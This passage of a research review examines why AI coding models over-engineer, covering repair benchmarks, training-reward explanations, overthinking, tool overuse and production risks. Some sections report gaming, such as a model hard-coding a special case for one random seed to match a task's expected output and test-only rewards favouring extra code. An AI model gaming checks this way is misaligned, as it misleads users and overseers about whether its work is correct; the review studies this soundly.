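| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 9.2%, 9.7%, 8.2% | 0.70, 0.75, 0.76 | 0.43, 0.44, 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | 4.6%, 10.7% | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.44, 0.51 |

Kimi K2.6 passed more than twice as many checkpoints as its predecessor, but its programs were more repetitive and had more of their complexity concentrated in oversized functions. GPT-5.5 improved in both performance and tidiness. A model's release date alone is therefore a poor predictor of how it will write code.

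### Why the results conflict

Both experiments tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Claude made much smaller repairs, but GPT-5.5 built tidier programs. The rankings differ because one experiment measures changes to existing code and the other measures the structure of new programs. A model that leaves existing code alone will do well on the first measure, but it will do badly on the second if it never reorganises its own program.

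Two older Claude models show a similar split between editing and writing. In the Java assignments, where the models started from nothing, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about 29% more lines per task than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the repair experiment, where they had a working function to preserve, Sonnet 4's excess was slightly lower with reasoning on for both, at 0.114 compared with 0.119.

Longer tasks also produce more complicated code. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that code smells increased with task complexity in both human and model code. Model code had more smells than human code, but the paper found no clear evidence that the size of this gap depended on task complexity. If developers give better models harder work, they will see more complicated code even if the models' tendency to over-engineer hasn't changed.

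The choice of which answers to measure can create a trend or hide one. Suppose a weak model solves 20 easy tasks with an average excess of 0.05. A stronger model solves the same tasks with the same excess on each, plus 20 harder ones with an average excess of 0.25. Its overall average is 0.15, three times the weak model's, although it did no worse on the tasks both solved. Including failed answers also skews the comparison, because a weak model's short, wrong answers then look simple. A fair comparison should therefore use tasks that both models solved.

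Differences in the software around a model can also be mistaken for differences between models. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the same 164 short problems under six arrangements of agents. The heavier arrangements produced code with 53% to 60% more lines and 33% to 44% higher cyclomatic complexity. SlopCodeBench ran models in their own developers' agent programs, so its results reflect those programs as well as the models. Goel and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by running every model in the same agent program.

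Differences in how developers train their models are the most likely explanation for much of the remaining variation in over-engineering. At similar levels of capability, the gaps between developers are often larger than those between small and large models or between low and high reasoning. These gaps can also persist across releases, as they did for the three Gemini Flash models that left more unneeded code than human programmers did.

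### The claim that survives

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that more capable models over-engineer more. On small repairs, the models that pass more tests make smaller and simpler changes, and neither model size nor reasoning has a consistent effect. But GPT-5.5's large repairs and Gemini 3.7 Flash's unneeded blocks are good evidence that greater capability doesn't reliably prevent over-engineering.

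More capable models may over-engineer more on feature work, where the request leaves room for additions and these models write more code that the tests don't require. The evidence for this is largely the DeepSWE result, and nobody has yet asked maintainers whether they would delete that code.

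## Why models choose elaborate solutions

Most capable models probably learn from much of the same public code, yet one fixes a function with two new lines and another with 60. An explanation of over-engineering has to cover both why many models do it and why some do it much more than others.

Models may choose elaborate solutions for five main reasons. They may imitate professional code, learn to add things because the people and models that judge their answers prefer additions, or benefit from extra code because they are graded only on tests. They may also lack information about the rest of the program, or treat a request for a repair as a request for robust code. More than one of these may be true, and some may cause others.

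### When the unneeded code appears

The extra code may simply be left over from debugging. While an agent looks for a bug, it adds print statements, trial checks and scripts. If agents often left these in, a clean-up step would solve most of the problem. To test this, Goel and colleagues decided in advance to accept the explanation if agents had written at least 40% of the unneeded material during debugging, and to look for causes in training if the share was below 15%.

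When added tests are counted, agents wrote 25.7% of the unneeded material during debugging steps, and nearly all of that was tests written before the fix. This share falls between the original rule's two limits, so the result under that rule is inconclusive. For code alone, a measure adopted after a trial run, the share was 3.9%, which is clear evidence against debugging as the explanation.

| What the agent was doing | Needed code blocks | Unneeded code blocks | Share unneeded |
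|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 9,799 | 3,315 | 25% |
| Revising the fix | 1,074 | 438 | 29% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 182 | 120 | 40% |
| Reproducing the bug | 76 | 33 | 30% |
| Cleaning up | 71 | 79 | 53% |

The steps that wrote the fix produced 83% of the unneeded code, but they also produced 86% of all code blocks, so a block from these steps is no more likely than average to be unneeded. Code written during debugging is more often unneeded, but very little of it ends up in the finished patch.

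The method could miss some debugging code because it counts a trial check as part of the fix if the agent later edited that check while writing the fix. No human checked the model's labels for the steps, though a second model agreed 89% of the time on whether a step was debugging. Counting all the code from revision steps as debugging would raise the share only to 14.8%. On the longer DeepSWE tasks, the share was 3.7%.

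Agents don't add most of this code as late polish either. In 3,031 patches that agents kept editing after all their own tests had passed, the number of code blocks rose only from 7,269 to 7,419. The agents had already written most of the unneeded code as part of their solutions. Leftover experiments can't be the main source, so any explanation has to account for why a model would write such code on purpose.

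### Imitation of professional code

Public code shows what programmers built but seldom why. A library checks its inputs because strangers will call it, and a web framework has a plug-in system because thousands of projects extend it. A model that learns to predict such files meets the checks and the plug-in system many times, usually without the circumstances that justified them. Tutorials make this worse, because they teach techniques for large systems with tiny examples. A tutorial on factories, which are pieces of code whose only job is to create other objects, might contain this:

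```python
class GreeterFactory:
    def create(self, language):
        if language == "en":
            return EnglishGreeter()
        if language == "fr":
            return FrenchGreeter()
        raise ValueError(f"Unknown language: {language}")
```

A human reader who sees an example that uses a factory to print a greeting knows that the task doesn't need one and that the example stands in for something bigger. A model may learn only that short greeting programs contain factories. If someone then asks it for a program that says hello in English, it is likely to write a factory, although `print("Hello")` would do.

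If imitation is the main cause, the extra code should resemble common public code. Models should also write simpler programs in languages where public code is simple, and training them on simpler examples should make their output simpler.

Some of what Sabra and colleagues found in Java code is consistent with models copying a form without its purpose. They counted 531 empty classes or methods in GPT-4o's solutions and 661 in OpenCoder-8B's. They suggest that a model may produce such placeholders as part of a broader pattern and never fill them in. But they had asked for code that compiles, so a model may sometimes have added an empty class just because the assignment mentioned that class.

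Models also repeat programmers' mistakes. Kadam describes an experiment by Asare and colleagues, who put GitHub's Copilot in situations where human developers had introduced security holes into C and C++ programs. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the fix. Sabra and colleagues likewise consider training data the most plausible source of the vulnerabilities they found in all five models they tested, but they infer this from how similar the models' faults were. This evidence does come from code, but it concerns security holes, which usually result from leaving something out rather than from adding too much, as in over-engineering.

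The best evidence that models copy the scale of their training examples comes from the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on minimal repairs. When fixing familiar kinds of bugs, it changed almost nothing beyond the fault. However, it learned this from about four thousand selected examples at the end of training, while the explanation concerns the mass of public code used at the start.

Other findings fit the imitation explanation less well. A model that imitated large systems should write needless classes, options and wrappers, but Wang and colleagues found these in only about one in ten of the longer patches. The agents in SlopCodeBench mostly did the opposite, adding new features to functions that were already too long. Imitation of public code also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.5 makes much larger repairs than Claude Opus 4.7, unless their developers trained them on very different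 code.

Researchers would need the training data, or several models trained on different code, to trace a needless factory pattern to its source. Kadam cites a review by He and colleagues, organised around the training-data causes of defects in generated code, and other work that links code smells to model size, architecture and prompt wording. The studies that measured excess edits and unneeded blocks in leading models examined only the models' output. Imitation of training code is therefore a plausible cause of over-engineering, but the evidence for it is indirect.

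### A preference for adding

In one puzzle, a single pillar at one corner holds up a Lego roof over a small figure. The task is to change the structure so that a masonry brick can sit on top without crushing the figure, and each added block costs ten cents. Meyvis and Yoon explain that most people add pillars. Removing the existing pillar and letting the roof rest on the base is simpler and cheaper.

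Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and colleagues ran this experiment for *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021). They told 98 participants only what it cost to add a block, and 40 of them removed the pillar, according to Science News Explores' *Most people will add something*. They told another 99 the same price and mentioned that removing pieces was free, and 60 removed the pillar. Removal was free in both groups, so the reminder changed only whether people thought of it.

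The full series had eight experiments and, according to Nature Asia, 1,153 participants, who also solved a geometrical puzzle and improved a miniature golf course. People were less likely to think of a useful removal when they had only one chance to notice that adding worked badly, or when something else took up their attention. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, three practice runs on a grid puzzle led more people to remove squares.

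The effect seems real but variable. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fillon and colleagues replicated it, as did Juvrud and colleagues to a lesser extent. Its strength also depends on the person and the task, judging by the title of *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*.

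A model could learn this human habit through preference training. A separate reward model often learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people judging the answers favour ones that add something, the language model learns to add things too.

The Lego experiment supports only part of that chain. Adams and colleagues found that people fail to think of removal, not that they reject it when they see it, and a judge comparing two finished patches doesn't have to think of the shorter one because it is already visible. The three developers who compared repairs for Zhu and colleagues nearly always found the smaller edit easier to review, but they were asked about ease of review and faithfulness to the original, which both favour small edits. They might have answered differently if asked which repair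 they would rather receive. Uhler and colleagues cite research in which people got more recognition for additions and considered removals less creative, and a judge of code could share that attitude.

### Tests of the same bias in models

Uhler and colleagues gave versions of these problems to people and to two OpenAI models. In one task, the solver had to make a pattern on a four-by-four grid symmetrical in both directions by filling or emptying as few squares as possible. In the other, the solver edited a summary of a newspaper article so that its length fell outside a forbidden range. In one version of the summary task, removing words was easier, because cutting six was enough but adding required at least 18.

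GPT-4 added rather than removed in 70.7% of its answers, compared with 57.0% for people. When removal was more efficient, people added less often but GPT-4 added more often. Its successor, GPT-4o, behaved like people in the summary task, but in the grid task its choices did not depend on which option was easier. Both models also lengthened the summary more often when told to "improve" it than when the instruction used a neutral verb.

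*More is More* (2024) also found a preference for addition in most of the models and tasks it covers. When the task was to improve a soup recipe, the preference weakened as the list of ingredients grew. If code works the same way, the bias should be strongest in short, simple functions, where a needless check is easiest to avoid.

None of this evidence comes from code, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models. Uhler and colleagues also counted an answer as additive whether or not it solved the problem. GPT-4o usually gave its grid solution both in words and as a drawing, but the two had the same number of filled squares in only 31% of cases, so many of its answers were not coherent solutions.

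A model could pick up the bias by imitating ordinary language, before any human judges its answers. Words such as "add" and "more" are more common in English texts than "subtract" and "less". Uhler and colleagues describe work by Winter and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 was more likely to continue a sentence about changing something with "adding" than with "removing", especially if the sentence was about improving it.

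### Length bias in training and judging

Preference training also rewards length, which is a better-documented fault. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, because longer answers more often cover what they wanted to know. The reward model may learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. The language model can then raise its score by writing more, even where the extra text adds nothing new. Kadam cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that length drove most of the improvement in reward during such training and traced this to the reward models. Language models that judge answers have a similar bias, so replacing the people with models doesn't remove it.

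Kadam considers this a plausible cause of verbose code but notes that the research didn't examine code quality. A longer answer may also contain more explanation around the same program. In one comparison that Kadam cites, models wrote code that was "shorter yet more complicated" than the reference solutions. Length bias could explain wordy comments and added documentation more easily than a dense one-line expression or an unnecessary class.

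### Rewards that check only the tests

A model that earns its reward by passing tests doesn't know exactly what they contain. Suppose it adds handling for empty lists, which nobody mentioned. Let *b* be the chance that this turns a failing attempt into a passing one, and *h* the chance that it breaks an attempt that would have passed. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, then

change in expected reward = *b* − *h*.

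This sum doesn't include the length of the code or the work of reading it. If the extra handling fixes two attempts in 100 and breaks one, training will make it more common, even though it made no difference in the other 97. A reviewer who had to read it in all 100 attempts might well want it removed.

If a check never affects any test result, a test-based reward neither encourages the model to add it nor discourages the habit if the model learned it elsewhere. Test-based rewards can therefore preserve some kinds of over-engineering that they didn't create, though they can also create other kinds.

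If this explanation is right, additions should be most common where a hidden test might check, such as the handling of unusual inputs, and models that train mainly on tests should make more of them. Some evidence from code supports this. About a third of the untested blocks that Goel and colleagues examined reproduced behaviour from the developers' own fix. A different set of tests could easily have checked that behaviour, so a model can often improve its chance of passing by writing more than the bug report asks for. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks also left more untested code, as they would if covering more possibilities helped them pass.

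Rewarding models for passing tests doesn't automatically favour extra code. In the repair experiment, models passed slightly more often when Zhu and colleagues asked them to preserve the original code. The extra code apparently broke more solutions than it fixed, so a reward for passing should discourage it on those tasks. Extra code may help more often in training, where tasks can be larger and their descriptions vaguer.

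Some of the extra material also doesn't improve a model's score. A plot legend, for example, seldom helps a function pass its tests. The tests that agents add make up most of their extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, but don't raise their scores. In the reward experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a small model made larger edits when its reward depended only on tests than when the reward also penalized edit size. That comparison shows that a penalty reduces edit size, but it doesn't show that the test reward caused the large edits.

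### The length bias in GRPO

The arithmetic of training can add a bias of its own. GRPO is a common algorithm for this kind of training. It has the model make several attempts at one task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage *A*, which is positive for better attempts and negative for worse ones. In its original form, GRPO divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the attempt, so each token in an attempt of length *L* gets a push of roughly

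*A* / *L*.

Suppose two failed attempts both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token of the short attempt gets a push of −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −0.001. Because training discourages each token of the long failure less, the model's wrong answers tend to get longer over time. Kadam cites Liu and colleagues, who found that this bias "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)".

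For correct attempts, the same division favours brevity. With an advantage of +1, the short attempt gets +0.01 per token and the long one +0.001. Over-engineered code works by definition, so the formula's bias towards length in incorrect attempts is a poor explanation for it. The tokens also include any reasoning the model writes before its answer, which can grow while the program stays the same. Researchers have shown that GRPO can lengthen a model's output, but not that this makes its code more complex.

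### Missing context

A model that receives a function without its callers has to guess which checks could ever fire. Let *q* be the chance that some caller passes an empty value, *D* the time someone would lose if the function mishandled it, and *c* the time that people will spend reading and maintaining a check. The check is worth adding if

*q* × *D* > *c*.

Suppose a check for empty values takes two minutes to read and has a 5% chance of saving two hours of debugging. It saves six minutes of debugging on average, so it is worth adding. But if the only caller already rejects empty values, the chance is actually zero and the check is wasted, even if 5% was a sensible guess.

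If models over-engineer mainly because they are unsure what inputs their code will receive, they should add fewer checks when they can see the callers or when the request states what the inputs will be. This uncertainty should lead only to extra checks and fallbacks, because it gives a model no reason to rewrite an algorithm or decorate a plot.

The short contest programs that Nogueira and colleagues measured fit this explanation, because the prompts described the input. Imitation would also explain them, since published contest solutions are short and don't validate their input. Wang and colleagues' whole-project patches had a lower share of defensive code, which fits too, but their study differed from the repair experiment in other ways.

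Sabra and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may try to handle many edge cases, which can make a program more robust but adds needless logic when the model can't infer the context. They also suggest that a model can't easily avoid redundant code without seeing the whole project, because it can't check whether anything uses that code. Both ideas are conjectures based on the pattern of warnings. They gave every model the same prompts, so they didn't test the effect of giving a model more context.

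Access to the project does not fully solve the problem. The agents that Goel and colleagues tested could all search and run the code, but they still left some unneeded blocks, some models far more than others. An agent with access to the callers may not have opened those files, and its log of actions would show whether it did.

If agents mostly guarded against impossible inputs, many of their unneeded blocks should have no effect on what the program does. Goel and colleagues found that only about one in nine had no effect, including guards that never fire and duplicate checks. This is weaker evidence against the missing-context explanation than it looks, because their scripts called the changed code directly. A script can pass an empty value that no real caller would send, and the guard then counts as a change in behaviour. Settling the question would require recording which inputs the functions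 receive when the whole program runs.

### A repair treated as a request for robust code

"Fix my function" can mean either find the mistake and restore what the programmer intended, or write a good function that does the job. In the second case, the existing code is only a draft, and a model may reasonably rewrite it, validate its inputs and improve its output. Zhu and colleagues argue that models behave as if they had received the second request, and call this a "task-framing mismatch".

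If framing explains the elaborate solutions, a few words about the kind of job should shrink the edits, even without new facts about the program. Edits did shrink in all 50 configurations when Zhu and colleagues asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible. The callers and tests were unchanged, so missing context can't explain the difference. Framing could also explain the rewritten algorithms and decorated plots, which missing information about callers does not.

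In the experiment, a fairly clear instruction reduced the average excess by only about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. The reduction also leaves the cause of the excess open, because an instruction can suppress a habit without addressing why it exists. For example, someone who always talks too loudly can whisper on request, but this doesn't show that they had misunderstood the situation before.

The prompt's wording may have caused part of the mismatch. The shared instructions called the model a Python expert and told it to use the function's documentation to understand the requirements. The user's message contained the words "fix and complete" and "I am trying to implement a function", and it introduced the code as "the function I have written so far". A reader could easily conclude that the function had never been finished.

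Both versions of the request contained these words, so the comparison is fair. But the excess in both may be larger than it would be if a user reported that a finished function had stopped working. The summary task is consistent with this, since replacing a neutral verb with "improve" made GPT-4 and GPT-4o add text more often. However, that task used prose, while the main evidence for framing comes from code.

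Framing describes how a model responds to a request, but it doesn't explain why the model leans towards robust code when the request is unclear. That tendency could come from professional code, from judges who like thorough answers, or from tests that sometimes reward extra handling. These other causes may therefore act through framing, so evidence for framing doesn't count against them.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

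Missing context and task framing are the easiest explanations to separate, because testing them doesn't require training a model. Researchers could take functions with planted bugs, as Zhu and colleagues did, and independently vary what the model sees and how the request describes the task.

| Change to the task | Expected result if missing context is the cause | Expected result if framing is the cause |
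|---|---|---|
| Show callers that never pass an empty list | Fewer checks for empty lists | Little change |
| Show callers that sometimes pass one | Checks for empty lists remain | Little change |
| Ask for "the mistake" and leave out "complete" | Little change | Fewer checks, rewrites and extra features |

The second row is a control, because a model that drops its checks whenever it sees more code, whatever that code does, isn't using the information about its inputs. If both kinds of change reduce the excess, comparing the two reductions would show which kind matters more for a given model.

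Goel and colleagues planned a related experiment with whole projects. They expected that asking a model to preserve the original code would cut unneeded edits by at least 20% in fix steps and by less than 10% in debugging steps. They did not run the experiment because debugging steps turned out to add so little unneeded code.

The other three explanations concern training, so to test them researchers would have to change the training or compare a model at different stages. To test imitation, they could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the original solutions and one with the same solutions without the unneeded code. Goel and colleagues recommend this kind of pruning as a remedy, but the comparison would also show how far models imitate the excess in their examples. Removing elaborate code from the first and largest stage of training would be a more direct test but far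 more expensive.

Researchers could test the reward explanation by training two copies of a model that differ only in their hidden tests. One copy's tests would stick to the stated requirements, while the other's would often try unstated edge cases. If models add defensive checks because training sometimes rewards them, the second copy should add more, including on new tasks where they don't help. If both copies write equally defensive code, the habit probably came from somewhere else.

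To test the preference explanation, researchers could show judges pairs of patches that behave identically on every input the program can receive, except that one patch has an extra check or layer, and ask which they would accept. The researchers would tell only half of the judges that the addition is unnecessary. If those judges prefer the shorter patch and the others prefer the longer one, preference training could teach over-engineering even though the judges don't want it.

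A developer with access to its own intermediate models could also measure the same repairs after each stage of training. The comparison would have to use tasks that every version solves, and count unneeded blocks and added complexity separately from length. If the excess were already large after the first stage, that would suggest imitation as the cause. A jump after preference training would suggest the judges, and a jump after training on tests would suggest the reward.

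## Whether the tendency extends beyond software

Several possible causes have little to do with code. If judges like thorough answers, or if training rewards a correct answer no matter how much work went into it, models will likely also do unnecessary work in mathematics and data analysis. But the habit may be limited to programming if it comes from copying professional code.

Either a model's process or its product can be elaborate. Suppose someone asks which of twelve monthly sales figures is the highest. One model reasons for three pages and answers "August". Another answers at once but adds a program that forecasts next year's sales. The reasoning takes time and money once, whereas someone has to check and maintain the program. Only the product is over-engineered, but a process that is regularly excessive would suggest that the habit is general.

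### Long reasoning on easy questions

Researchers call excessive reasoning "overthinking". Kadam quotes an early definition by Chen and colleagues, who describe it as spending excessive computation on simple problems "with minimal benefit". The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that reasoning models wrote tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for only a marginal gain. It also reports that when Fan and colleagues gave models questions that lacked a necessary premise, the models identified the gap early but went on generating guesses about what the user meant.

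Extra reasoning can also make answers worse. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut a model's reasoning off at each line break and made the model answer from what it had written so far. This showed when it first reached the correct answer. If its final answer was also correct, the remaining reasoning was merely verbose. If the final answer was wrong, they called the overthinking harmful. These are the results for R1-VL, a model that answers questions about images:

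| | AI2D (diagrams) | MathVerse (maths with figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 79.6% | 26.2% |
| Reasons for as long as it likes | 80.3% | 52.8% |
| Stops at the first correct answer | 88.1% | 68.5% |

Reasoning doubled the model's accuracy on the maths problems but added less than a point on the diagrams. The model also reached a correct answer and then abandoned it on 7.8% of the diagram questions and 15.7% of the maths problems.

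Stopping a model at its first correct answer requires the answer key, so nobody could do it in practice. The method also counts a correct answer as lost when a model wavering between two guesses lands on the right one and then switches to the other. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should matter most in multiple-choice questions, but they found harmful overthinking in only 11% of those, compared with 24% of questions with free answers. This makes pure guesswork an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't show how much of the loss is real.

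*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports a similar loss in six other models. Their accuracy fell by an average of between 5.64 and 13.40 percentage points from the most accurate point in their reasoning to the end. The models with the most redundant reasoning didn't necessarily lose the most accuracy. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the most accurate point is identified only afterwards and may rank highest partly by luck.

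*SLMJury* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the length in advance. Its experiments had small models judge whether other models' answers were correct. On GSM-Plus, a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B was right 96.01% of the time with a budget of ten tokens, but only 85.50% with 8,192. With more room to reason, it followed the plausible steps in a wrong solution and accepted the result. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the longer budget raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.43% to 94.55%. Longer reasoning can therefore directly cause errors, at least in small models, but it improves accuracy on other tasks.

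The right amount of reasoning also depends on the model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues, who found that the best reasoning length shrinks as models become more capable. A model that reasons for as long as its weaker predecessor may therefore overthink more.

### Reasoning about code

*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) examined overthinking in programming. Six reasoning models attempted 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, and 21 graduate students rated the resulting 600 chains of reasoning. In 33.5% of the chains, the raters found steps that did not advance the solution.

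Most of these wasted steps were redundant. For example, a plan to download and unpack a file ended by repeating its order of error handling. Xue and colleagues distinguish redundancy from overthinking, which they divide into two kinds. In self-debate, a model keeps revisiting the same options without choosing one. When asked to count the brackets in a table, one model went back and forth between several search patterns and ways of looping over the cells. In reasoning beyond the requirements, a model adds work the task doesn't require. When asked to plot some random walks, one model planned two-dimensional walks from a fixed origin, with axis labels and a title, although one-dimensional walks without labels would have been enough.

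This last kind of overthinking can easily turn into over-engineering, because a planned title tends to end up in the program, while self-debate may not show up there.

Xue and colleagues also asked the models to solve tasks again with fewer steps. On standard tasks, cutting 10–30% of the steps often made no difference to success, but on hard tasks even a 10% cut usually led to failure. After one cut of 42%, the model did not read the input file or write the output. The models wrote only about six steps per task because the prompt told them to organise their reasoning into numbered steps. Their usual reasoning may contain more that can be cut safely.

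The raters complained even more often about omissions, which they found in 44.5% of the chains. The most common was a failure to handle unusual inputs. In one task, the model had to correlate scores with grades, and the raters objected that its plan didn't check for missing columns or non-numeric scores, though the task mentioned neither. Zhu and colleagues drew on the same collection of tasks but counted similar checks as excess when models added them to a repair. New code may need checks that a repair doesn't, but a model trained to please raters like these would learn to add such checks.

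Kadam, whose literature search ran to October 2026, knows of no direct measurement of whether models that reason at length also write long programs. Xue and colleagues recorded whether programs passed their tests but not how complex they were. To measure this directly, researchers could run the same model at several reasoning lengths and compare the complexity of its programs on tasks it solved at every length.

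### Needless tool calls

Many models can call tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. *SMART* (2025) takes the questions a model can answer correctly without a tool and defines the tool overuse rate as the share on which it calls one anyway. In an early test, the agents XAgent and AgentGPT received 50 school maths questions that needed no tools, with instructions to use tools only when necessary. Both still called tools repeatedly.

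In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Each model first tried every question eight times without tools. Questions it answered correctly at least half the time counted as easy for that model, and the rest as hard. The model then tried the questions again with the option of using tools.

| Model | Easy: accuracy without → with tools | Easy: calls per question | Hard: accuracy without → with tools | Hard: calls per question |
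|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2% → 17.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.0% → 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9% → 62.9% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 0.44 | 23.4% → 68.5% | 0.33 |
| Average of six leading models | 93.2% → 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% → 46.0% | 0.58 |

Tools helped on hard questions and usually hurt on easy ones, yet the models called them almost equally often on both. Zeng and colleagues think the calls filled the models' context with useless material and disrupted their reasoning.

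The tool calls alone are unlikely to explain the whole loss. GLM-4.6 made only nine calls per 100 easy questions, but its accuracy fell by five points. If the calls caused all of that drop, more than half of them would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The way the questions were sorted probably exaggerates the changes as well. Questions that a model happened to get right without tools were more likely to count as easy, so its accuracy on them would tend to fall on a second try anyway. The same effect would inflate the gains on hard questions.

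The evidence that models misjudge when to call a tool is stronger. Zeng and colleagues had models answer each question 1,024 times without tools to measure how reliably they could solve it. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions it nearly always got right unaided. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 both often called no tool on questions they almost always got wrong.

Rewards may be part of the cause. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depended only on the final answer, its tool use grew by 65%. That reward resembles those based only on passing tests, which may encourage defensive code. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) suggests that models can tell when they already know the answer, but make needless calls because they fail to act on that knowledge.

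### Choosing a method

Needless tool calls are part of how a model works. To test whether models also over-engineer products other than ordinary software, researchers could give a model a task they know a simple method can handle and record what it builds. For example, the task might be to predict house prices from a table of 60 rows, where a straight-line formula does as well as a neural network. Researchers could also check whether the model uses a language model where a fixed rule would do, or designs a team of agents for work that one agent could do.

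*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question, though its models compared finished solutions rather than choosing what to build. The researchers collected 895 machine-learning programs that agents had written for 26 tasks and grouped them into 18,438 pairs. For each pair, a model read both programs and a description of the data, then predicted which program would score better.

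| Way of choosing | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Always pick the more complex program | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 61.5% |
| Run both and compare them on held-back data | 72.2% |

Greater complexity barely predicted quality, so an agent that always chose the more complex program would gain almost nothing on average. The two models did better than that rule, so they weren't simply choosing the more complex option. In one case, people preferred a deep neural network, but the model correctly chose LightGBM, a simpler method based on decision trees, because there was little data.

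This is some evidence against a general taste for complexity, but recognising a good simple method is easier than thinking of one. People in the Lego experiments often failed to think of removing a block, and a model might likewise start with a neural network because nothing prompted it to consider a simpler method.

Experiments on the preference for adding test the solutions models come up with themselves. In *More is More*, models had to make two Lego towers of four and five bricks equal in height with as few pieces as possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 attempts, while Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98.1% of its valid answers. Adding a brick is as simple as removing one, so these results show a preference for adding or removing rather than for complexity, and that preference differs between models.

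There is less evidence about teams of agents. In the experiment with six arrangements of GPT-4o agents, the heavier arrangements produced longer code, but the researchers had chosen the arrangements.

### Methods that are too simple

Models also choose methods that are too simple. Suppose a shop wants to detect customers who ask for a refund, and a model writes this:

```python
def wants_refund(message):
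    return "refund" in message.lower()
```

The function misses "I want my money back" and flags "I don't need a refund". A language-model call could be the right choice here, though it would be excessive for checking whether a voucher field is blank.

*DSGym* (2026) describes a "simplicity bias" in agents that analyse data. It tests them on past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. On the hard competitions, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort submitted a valid entry 85.7% of the time but beat the median human entry only 14.3% of the time. No other model tested did better. Some agents took shortcuts, such as predicting a median value when the task called for a model that analyses images.

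Those scores don't show how often simplicity caused a poor result, because a complex method can also predict badly. The agents sometimes switched to something easier because they couldn't install the software they needed or ran out of time while training a large model. More reasoning helped GPT-5.1 on the easy competitions, where its share of entries above the human median rose from 41.7% to 75%. On the hard ones, the share was 10.3% with no reasoning, 7.1% with medium effort and 14.3% with high effort.

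Simple algorithms can also be too slow. Kadam cites a benchmark in which GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human reference solutions. GPT-4 is an old model, and programs can be slow for other reasons, but a naive algorithm is a common cause.

A shortcut can even add code. In one of the chains Xue and colleagues examined, the model had to add a random number to a count. It planned a special case for one random seed to make the result match the example in the task. The extra branch made the program more complex without helping to explain why the results differed.

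### A taste for complexity or poor calibration

These failures make it unlikely that models have a general preference for complexity. A model with that preference might waste effort on easy tasks, but it shouldn't fall back on a median when the task needs an image model. Poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's effort and what the task requires, explains both errors. For example, a model that always does five units of work does four too many on a task that needs one and four too few on a task that needs nine, even if it has no preference for complexity.

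The tool experiment comes close to this pattern, with 0.53 calls on easy questions and 0.58 on hard ones. The survey of reasoning models likewise reports that they often reason too long about simple problems and too little about complex ones. Long reasoning can also be too shallow. *The Deterministic Horizon* summarises work by Wang and colleagues, who found that models used 225% more tokens and switched between ideas 418% more often in wrong answers than in correct ones, because they abandoned lines of reasoning too early.

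Besides taking shortcuts in the competitions, the agents in DSGym sometimes rewrote sophisticated algorithms from scratch for biology tasks, although the libraries they had been given already contained suitable functions. *DSGym* attributes this to limited knowledge of those libraries, so some needless complexity may arise because the agents don't know the simpler option.

Calibration doesn't explain why some models do more than others on the same task. The available results suggest that over-editing and needless tool use are separate habits, because the models that made the largest repairs didn't make the most needless tool calls. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's models made the largest repairs and Claude models made much smaller ones. In the tool-use experiment, GPT-5.2 made only 0.10 calls per easy question, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made 0.44. The comparison is rough because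 the two experiments used different versions of these models.

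## What added complexity does to production systems

Reviewers spend time on unneeded code even if it works perfectly. A company that runs software for customers also has to know whether that code makes the software fail more often. A production system, meaning one that real users depend on, faces bad inputs, broken networks and heavy traffic that its tests may not include. Extra checks and fallbacks can protect it from these problems, but they can also cause new failures.

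### Errors that nobody sees

A fallback is dangerous when it returns a believable but wrong value. In this example, a European shop fetches an exchange rate to show its prices in yen:

```python
def price_in_yen(euros):
    try:
        rate = fetch_rate("EUR", "JPY")
    except Exception:
        rate = 1.0
    return euros * rate
```

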